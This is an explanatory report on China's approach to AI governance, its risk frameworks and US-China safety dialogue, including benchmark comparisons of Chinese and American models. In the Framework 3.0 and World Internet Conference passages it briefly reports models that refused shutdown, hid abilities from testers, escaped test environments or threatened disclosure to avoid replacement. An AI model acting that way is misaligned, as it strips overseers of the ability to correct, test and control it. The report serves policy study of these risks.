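Chinese leaders argue that every country has a right to develop AI, and that no country should use safety or national security to justify holding another back. They accept that AI is dangerous, and want governments to control the dangers while spreading the technology as widely as possible, under international rules that the UN helps write.

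Xi Jinping made the fullest recent statement of this position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in his first in-person speech at the World AI Conference, China's biggest annual AI event. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he described AI as an engine of world growth and said it must stay "always under human control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials make the same complaint about American chip restrictions, though Xi did not name the United States.

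### Equal rights to a public good

Xi first put these ideas together in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Under the initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Xi's government also used it to condemn technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and to ask countries to keep making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, singled out that request in its 2024 *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report").

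The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. The translated text, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Chinese diplomats use "public good" to mean a benefit the whole world should share. Economists define it more narrowly, as something like street lighting that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else, which excludes scarce goods such as advanced chips. Calling AI a public good makes export restrictions look like a wrong done to everybody, not only to China. Premier Li Qiang also used the phrase when he opened that month's conference in Shanghai, where he said that humanity should always control AI, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation behind the aisafetychina newsletter.

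The argument is most persuasive when applied to countries that have no AI industry. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned against "new historical injustice". Countries that came late to industrial machinery suffered for it for generations, and most had no say in the rules of the economy that followed. If a few rich countries now decide who may buy chips and which models are safe, the same could happen again.

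Xi backed this with offers of help, which Chinese diplomats call capacity building. Over five years China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, and it will help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. Mbachu reported in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (2026) that trainees from Indonesia and Laos were already studying industrial automation at a college in Suzhou, "along with the Chinese perspective on AI".

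A thousand places a year is not many for the whole developing world, and China has commercial reasons to offer them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a Stanford forum on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of free Chinese models as a rare chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality above its political preferences. But she adds that the offers probably matter more to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world.

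### Why falling behind counts as a danger

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for risks ranging from faulty models to foreign blockades. They pair it with development in a standard formula. A recent version appears in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. The committee gives development and security equal weight, while making innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention both the starting point and the goal of its work.

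That sentence is little help to an official who has to choose between a faster launch and a longer test. But development and security conflict less if a lack of development is itself a security problem, and the committee treats it as one. Its list of supply-chain risks includes unnamed countries using monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. The same chapter covers false outputs and poisoned training data. The committee also says, in its pages on cyberattacks, that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. A country with weaker AI will struggle to defend its networks against attackers who have stronger AI.

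The Trump administration reasons in much the same way when it treats the American lead as a safety measure. Both governments think it is dangerous to be behind, so the US concludes that it must stay ahead, while China does not accept that anyone may stop it from catching up.

Neither conclusion leaves much room for slowing down. In an opinion article, *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), the economist John Rapley describes the Chinese attitude as being that the Americans are welcome to slow down their own models if those models worry them. Consistent with that description, China's foreign ministry criticized Dario Amodei's call for a joint slowdown that would have left the chip restrictions in place.

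Xi objects to other countries defining national security too broadly, but a committee that classifies export controls under AI safety has done the same. China's own draft export controls on AI, published in October 2026, make his objection harder to sustain.

### What the risk framework contains

TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, the second version a year later and the third on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. The framework is the most detailed public guide to how Chinese officials think about AI risk. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and found leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei among its contributors.

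Version 2.0 sorts the risks into three categories:

| Category | Where the harm comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risks | Faults in models, algorithms and data | False outputs, biased training data, decisions that nobody can explain |
| Application risks | Failure or misuse when people use AI | Banned or misleading content, cyberattacks, deepfakes, knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
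| Derivative risks | Wider effects on society and the environment | Job losses, strain on electricity and water, challenges to the social order, AI competing with humans for control |

China's AI safety governance framework puts content risks in the same category as cyberattacks. The first version listed "risks of information and content safety" first among cyberspace risks, ahead of the use of AI for hacking, as the risk table in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows. A Western reader would probably consider a ban on a political statement censorship and attack code a safety problem, but the Chinese drafters treat both the statement and the code as harmful output that the provider has a duty to stop.

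The framework's passage on weapons would be familiar to US officials. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes it as saying that extremists or terrorists could use AI "to acquire relevant know-how" and then make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The drafters recommend that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. They also warn that criminals could retrain open-source models for malicious purposes. According to Sheehan and Singer, this was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models that anyone can download, a field in which Chinese companies lead.

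The derivative category includes the risk that AI will weaken the value of labour and upend "conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education". It also includes the possibility that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control". The drafters put these risks in one category because they sort harms by source rather than severity. They rate severity on a separate scale, which runs from "low" to "extremely serious" according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A system's place on the scale depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

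Version 3.0 is more concrete about loss of control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It names no company, but the last case matches what OpenAI and other American developers disclosed in the summer of 2026. It also says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether it will outrun human prediction and control. Much of the rest deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions.

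Chinese officials do not always mean the same thing by "control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explained in the DigiChina forum that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found Xi's phrase "loss of control" more telling because she knew of no earlier occasion when he had used it about AI. But a party journal had just published an essay in which human control meant preserving human judgment and power in general, and she was not sure that China's leaders share the specific fear of AI systems with aims of their own. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy looked for a Chinese definition of AI "loss of control" for their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) and found none. Negotiators could therefore agree on the phrase and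 later discover that they had meant different things.

### What AI is for at home

At home, the government mainly wants AI to raise productivity. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that officials and experts at the 2026 Shanghai conference called AI "a key variable to drive high-quality economic growth". Sheehan and Singer write that the party hopes AI can help with China's ageing population and persistent deflation.

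The main programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. It aims to bring AI into scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Its targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets measure how many people and firms use AI, whereas the American plans described earlier measure success by who has the best models and who buys them. China could therefore meet its targets with models somewhat behind the best.

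In Shanghai, Xi tied AI Plus to the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) and said the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth at least a trillion yuan. The plan also aims for self-reliance in chips. In their proposals for it, party leaders called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other core technologies. According to a Carnegie Endowment report on China's AI safety institutions (2025), Beijing wants self-sufficiency at every level of AI, from chips upwards. Meanwhile, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is working around its shortage of computing power with hardware changes and open models.

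Relief from US chip restrictions is valuable to China as long as its companies need American chips. As China becomes more self-reliant by improving its own chips, Beijing would have less reason to offer anything in return for that relief.

Fast AI adoption could put people out of work, which the Communist Party has reason to fear because it bases much of its authority on rising living standards. Rapley reports that the government has pressed employers to slow job losses and encouraged schools to teach students to use AI. Companies are therefore under pressure both to adopt AI quickly and to keep their staff, and the adoption targets are numerical.

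The party also intends to keep control of what people read and write. From its point of view, a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day is publishing text that no editor has checked. Sheehan and Singer conclude that China's main reason for adopting binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

### The rules that companies must follow

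China began to regulate AI earlier than the United States did at federal level, and it did so one application at a time:

- **Recommendation algorithms.** Since March 2022, platforms that can sway public opinion have had to register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. They must promote "mainstream values" and let users switch off personalised recommendations. Delivery platforms must also protect drivers' pay and rest.
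- **Generated content.** Since August 2023, public chatbots and image generators have had to respect "core socialist values". Services that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch.
- **Labelling.** Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.

These rules serve information control most directly. The regulator uses registration to learn who can influence the public, the assessment to check a model's answers before the public sees them, and labels to help trace rumours. Ordinary users also benefit, because labels make fraud harder and drivers get some protection from software that sets impossible delivery times.

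The rules also protect growth. The 2023 measures on generated content do not apply to research or to tools that a company uses internally, so a factory can adopt AI without passing a political test. The measures also include the formula of equal weight for development and security. In practice, Beijing supervises the content AI produces for the public much more closely than industry's use of AI.

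The Chinese government was in no hurry to pass a general AI law, according to Concordia AI's reading of its legislative plans in *AI Safety in China #21*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration now prefers to keep its influence by updating the framework each year instead of issuing new binding rules.

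Given this record, many Chinese specialists nonetheless wonder why Washington expects to lead talks on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that they believe China already has a fairly complete system of AI regulation, while the United States lacks even a basic federal one. The question is fair, but a regulatory system built around content may be little help with a model that escapes its test environment.

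### What Beijing expects from the talks

China's first concern is equal standing. On 28 September 2026, four days after the Washington summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In a May essay, which aisafetychina summarises, Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that reciprocity would involve both sides sharing incident reports, methods for testing models and ways to detect deepfakes. She said China would not agree to be "folded passively into" reviews that the United States had designed alone.

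Equal standing has practical value for Beijing because a government treated as an equal can help decide what counts as a serious incident or a dangerous model, rather than having to accept US definitions. Bessent's remark that China came to talk because it was behind will not have reassured Beijing that it would be treated that way.

China also expects the agenda to leave room to discuss technology restrictions. TC260 has written that cutting off chips is an AI safety risk, and by that reasoning a safety dialogue that excludes chips omits one of the risks. The official texts do not make relief from these restrictions a condition for talks, and China agreed to the 2026 dialogue without it. Cai would accept a narrower promise that neither side will use AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

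China expects its talks with the US to support a wider system of AI governance. Guo said in the same answer that the UN should have a central role in AI governance. Xi had called in July for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", and had welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The 2025 framework named the UN, the G20, APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies as places to develop rules. An agreement with Washington is therefore more useful to Beijing if other countries can later adopt it. This is very close to what Kratsios meant by a "drift toward global governance", which he warned against.

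Beijing's official texts suggest that it would rather agree on general principles before it discloses technical details. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons was one such agreement on principle. The texts list many principles, from human control to fairness, but contain little about showing a rival how Chinese models perform. The side with less computing power has an obvious reason for secrecy, because detailed test results could reveal the capabilities of its models and the limits of its chips.

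Chinese experts are less cautious than these texts. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Before the Beijing summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Beijing thus tends to prefer principles, but it can give way on a practical matter, as it did in September when it accepted an incident channel.

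### The argument inside China

Some of China's best-known scientists take the most extreme risks seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in writing "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Scholars have made similar arguments to readers at home. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, wrote *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), an article on a safety "bottom line" for AI. Weng proposes that China design its rules to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident", and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and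 systems with backups.

Others see this as a distant problem. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked the danger a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. The specialists and company staff whom Geopolitechs describes were busy with chip restrictions, registration, copyright and content rules. An executive who may lose a product launch over a chatbot's political answers has a more immediate reason to worry about those answers than about runaway AI.

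Not all developers fit that picture. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, have both spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and about testing it for safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tries to reconcile the two camps in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), or "AI safety governance blue book". It describes safety as the core of a "development flywheel", in which innovation leads to wider use and wider use to more innovation. That makes safety a condition for growth, which is easier to argue for in Beijing than restraint.

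Chinese scholars also disagree about how much the two countries should settle between themselves. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards an effective system. Cai replied, in effect, that AI governance must not become a closed club. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already argued in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), or "Beyond the nuclear analogy trap", that modelling AI governance on Cold War arms control overlooks real differences between the technologies and ignores every country except the two rivals. China's official insistence on the UN is closer to the view of Cai, Su and Jia, but its decision to open a separate channel with Washington partly reflects the other view.

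Chinese ministries have different priorities because they have different jobs. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, the Cyberspace Administration issued an initiative on governing AI agents, while the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission issued an action plan for development cooperation. The foreign ministry manages the talks, and its diplomats can promise an exchange on model testing, but the regulator and the companies hold the information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who agree on a dialogue without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow through will get "a channel rather than a process". The same applies to Washington, where staff also change with each president.

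### Is the safety language only diplomacy?

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a concern among US critics that Beijing will use safety talks as a "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. These critics point to a history of evasion in arms control and military communication. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group makes a milder argument in the DigiChina forum. She writes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter when Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are near the front, China's leaders gain credibility abroad by sharing foreign concerns. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

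The language seems to be meant for a domestic audience as well as a foreign one. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and had used the first version to plan national standards within four months. The framework's list of technical countermeasures also suggests a domestic purpose, though the English translation and some talk of cooperation meant that it served diplomacy too.

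The party also has a selfish reason to mean what it says. It has spent decades making sure no organisation in China can act outside its control, and an AI system that escaped human control would escape the party's too. Officials can fear this without sharing any of the philosophy behind Western work on AI safety.

The measures China has enacted are less impressive. Concordia AI found that the first national standards on AI security dealt with present harms, not the dangers of the most advanced models. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI that added no new legal requirements, and new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The safeguards against weapons misuse and loss of control, such as the emergency stops and "one-click control" in version 2.0 of the safety framework, are recommendations. Version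 3.0 is not mandatory either, although Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)).

China's record therefore supports different judgments of its sincerity on different risks. It is clearly sincere about controlling political content, because companies cannot launch a public chatbot without satisfying the regulator. Its concern about terrorism and cyberattack is credible, since China would be a target and has described its fears in detail to its own developers. On loss of control, officials have moved from silence to specific warnings in about two years, but they have not yet required companies to take precautions. American policy has a similar gap because testing before release is voluntary, so China's lack of binding rules is weak evidence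 of bad faith.

China could close the gap by extending a procedure it already uses. Its regulator can hold back a chatbot that gives politically unacceptable answers, and it could do the same to a model that helps with weapons or evades its testers. After Xi's speech, Schaefer expected Beijing to step up testing before release and tighten the rules on what companies may publish. By October 2026, Chinese legal experts were circulating draft AI laws, according to the headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

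## How far the two risk assessments differ

American and Chinese officials name many of the same dangers from AI. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that cyberattacks, biological misuse, major model failures and loss of human control could harm both countries. ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026) reports his remarks and Michael Kratsios's wish to talk to China about "avoiding shared risks".

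The American and Chinese lists of AI risks have grown more alike since 2024, but that is weak evidence of agreement. Two governments can both fear an AI-assisted cyberattack while disagreeing about how soon it will come, who will launch it and what to do beforehand. The United States and China remain further apart on these questions than on which risks to list.

### Which harms each side lists

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the lists in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers marked 430 passages about AI risks or governance, line by line, and sorted them by subject.

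They then rated the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed that the two countries shared an understanding of it. "Moderate" meant that there were also key differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
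| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; testing models, including by simulated attack |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are mostly about ordinary product quality, which the two governments have little need to discuss at a summit. The official talks cover subjects that fall under "dangerous capabilities", where the overlap was only moderate.

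The two assessments approached chemical risks differently. In American documents, the question was how much extra help an AI system would give a weapon-maker who already had internet access. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The same model could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might refuse every request that names a toxin but still help a trained chemist solve the practical problems of making one.

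Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades control, but American documents discussed these risks far more. American developers also worried about AI that is unusually good at persuading people. Chinese documents rarely mentioned this, even though Chinese regulators have long watched for algorithms that could mobilise the public.

The study is out of date because both countries' policies have changed since the documents it compares were written. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese documents predate all three versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The researchers also settled their ratings through discussion and did not formally measure how often they agreed, and they warned that documents may not show how a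 policy works in practice.

The Chinese list has grown since then. Framework 2.0 added the weapons and loss-of-control passages described earlier, and version 3.0 dealt separately with AI agents and with AI in robots and other machines. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar, explained the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") by saying that what agents do online can now affect the physical world.

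*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November 2026 by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, gives a still longer list of risks. Its writing group came from Chinese institutions, although one of the project's three leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The list covers deception, self-replication and loss of control over artificial superintelligence, but leaves out military uses. The group cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of models that had reached real outside systems during tests, and Anthropic's experiments in which models threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced. Part of the new overlap between the Chinese and US risk assessments therefore comes from Chinese experts reading American disclosures.

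The US government's list of AI risks has meanwhile become shorter. Trump's officials still include cyberattacks and weapons, but they treat rules against algorithmic discrimination as a burden, and Trump calls the existential threat a hoax. On loss of control, official Chinese documents are now closer to the views of American AI companies than to those of the White House.

The two governments may also mean different things by "safety". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used software to find which words appear within fifteen words of "safety" more often than chance would predict in official texts from 2023 to 2025. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together. In the American texts, "safety" scored highest with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the equivalent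 term, *anquan*, scored highest with "stability" (0.24), followed by "testing" and "rights and interests" (both 0.23). Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that international coordination fails because they are not discussing the same thing.

The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. *Anquan* means security as well as safety, so comparing it with "safety" alone creates some of the difference. "Stability" need not mean political order either, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require companies to provide a stable service. The second-closest Chinese word, "testing", could easily appear in an American engineering standard. The study gives negotiators a reason to define their terms, but it does not show that they would fail if they tried.

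### How likely the harms are, and how soon

Many people in Washington think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive soon and give a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026), who writes a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, compares this to a "race to the bomb" and says it became a key reason for American chip controls. Chan found little sign of the same belief in Beijing. China's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once in passing, and the AI Plus programme does not mention it directly. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, the *People's Daily* explained it as AI that can handle many tasks rather than just one.

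Chan also looked at what the government was doing. Beijing had hesitated to import Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. It had left data centres to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it was encouraging developers to release open models that foreigners could copy. If it had expected a decisive AI system within a few years, it would probably have bought every chip it could and kept its best models secret.

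Chinese developers talk about AGI much more freely. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek in 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the next step. But they rarely give dates as early as American developers do. Chan cites a DeepSeek researcher who warned that AI could take over human work in ten to twenty years. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. Some Chinese developers also think coming second would be tolerable. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical approach once somebody has proved it works.

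The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that the party now considers general intelligence both attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it together with widespread use of AI. Some of its evidence for what the party thinks is weak because it comes from remarks by Wu, who runs a company.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, a month after Chan wrote, gave each side something to cite. It was the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). The mention takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. The government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an internet forum post. The plan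 uses the Chinese term that the *People's Daily* had given a modest meaning. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had just produced seven of the world's 28 highest-rated language models.

Chinese officials have sounded more worried since then, as Framework 3.0's warning about self-improving AI shows. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

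The World Internet Conference report gives the clearest Chinese ranking of risks by urgency, though it says it represents no country's position. Crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems come first because they already do substantial harm. Damage to jobs and education is building more slowly. The report describes the likelihood and triggers of catastrophic risks as uncertain, but says the possible consequences justify testing before release. It also advises caution in developing anything that could lead to superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable.

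In late 2026, Trump and his officials expect AI to decide which country leads the world, so they want to go faster. Chinese officials seem to expect slower change, yet they write about loss of control as a danger to prepare for. Western commentators often describe the Americans as worried about distant catastrophe and the Chinese as worried about present harms. This fits many American researchers and many Chinese regulators, but not the two governments.

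The Chinese public is much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In its 2024 *AI Monitor*, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries. In China, 83 per cent of respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos recruits online, so its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than China's population as a whole.

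Those figures are a poor guide to government views. Ipsos asked about products and services, and a person can enjoy a chatbot while fearing an AI-designed virus. Both governments have also acted against public opinion. China regulates chatbots strictly although its people are optimistic, and the Trump administration has resisted new rules although Americans are wary.

### Who is expected to cause the harm

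The two governments disagree most openly about who is dangerous. American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models, and Beijing accuses the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as ABC News reported. Each government's formal work on AI risk reflects this suspicion. In China, TC260 lists foreign export controls among supply-chain dangers. In the United States, the AI Action Plan led to government tests of Chinese models.

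The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs those tests. Its first report, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, lists the DeepSeek models' weaker performance, higher cost and poorer security, and warns that security flaws and censorship could threaten consumers and American national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*.

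Lutnick's phrase mixes a safety warning with a sales argument for American products. Poor security is a good reason to warn American companies off a model, but slow or expensive software does not threaten national security. CAISI gave buyers both the warning and the sales argument by reporting on security together with speed and cost.

The two countries disagree more deeply about censorship. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, NIST found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. American testers count censored answers as a defect, but the Chinese regulator requires them from public chatbots and would count uncensored answers as the risk.

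CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more useful for judging ability. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the testers describe nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* gets a capability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

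pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its own capability. The testers then put the capability scores on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

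The gap between the two models varied widely by task. DeepSeek V4 solved 97 per cent of the problems in one mathematics competition, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5. It scored an estimated 32 per cent on hard hacking challenges, against 71 for GPT-5.5, and 44 per cent on translating programs from one computer language to another, against 78.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's published results put the gap at about two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its set before seeing any results and included tasks that were not public, which a developer cannot easily train for. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is therefore more convincing, although CAISI wrote some of the tests and works for a government that wants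 to show American models are ahead.

A later test is harder to dismiss as American salesmanship because Britain took part. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, on ExploitBench. The benchmark gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June.

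CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 itself on cloud chips because DeepSeek publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters). Chinese testers can't do this with closed American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict use of their services in China. Chinese experts depend more on what American companies choose to disclose, so an incident channel could give China information that it can't easily get by testing.

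### How the gap changes what looks urgent

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail depend on what one measures:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
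| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on general benchmark scores | About 3 months |

The last two rows come from the research group Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" and AI researcher Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a figure of 93 days, almost the same as Raschka's. It adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index. All these comparisons use released models, so they exclude any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

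The gap determines how much early warning US officials can hope to get from testing American models first. At present, when they find a dangerous ability, they have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model that has it. They will therefore worry about how fast the ability spreads and who will have it next. A Chinese open-weight model alarms them even if Beijing has no hostile plans, because neither government can recall it after release.

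Beijing sees itself as exposed during the same months to attackers with better AI. Sun told ABC News that Chinese policy documents name finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as vulnerable. Both governments therefore see cyberattacks as an urgent threat, but the United States wants to stop strong models from spreading, while China wants access to them or to the chips needed to build its own.

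China's lag also makes loss of control look like another country's problem, since the most capable models and the best-documented escapes from test environments are American. If Chinese developers caught up, they would encounter new dangers first, without American disclosures to warn them, and Chinese officials would have more reason to test for loss of control themselves.

### What each side does about the risks

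Leading American companies publish more safety testing than Chinese ones do, but they have been weakening some of their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators. The table shows the American and Chinese companies:

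| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
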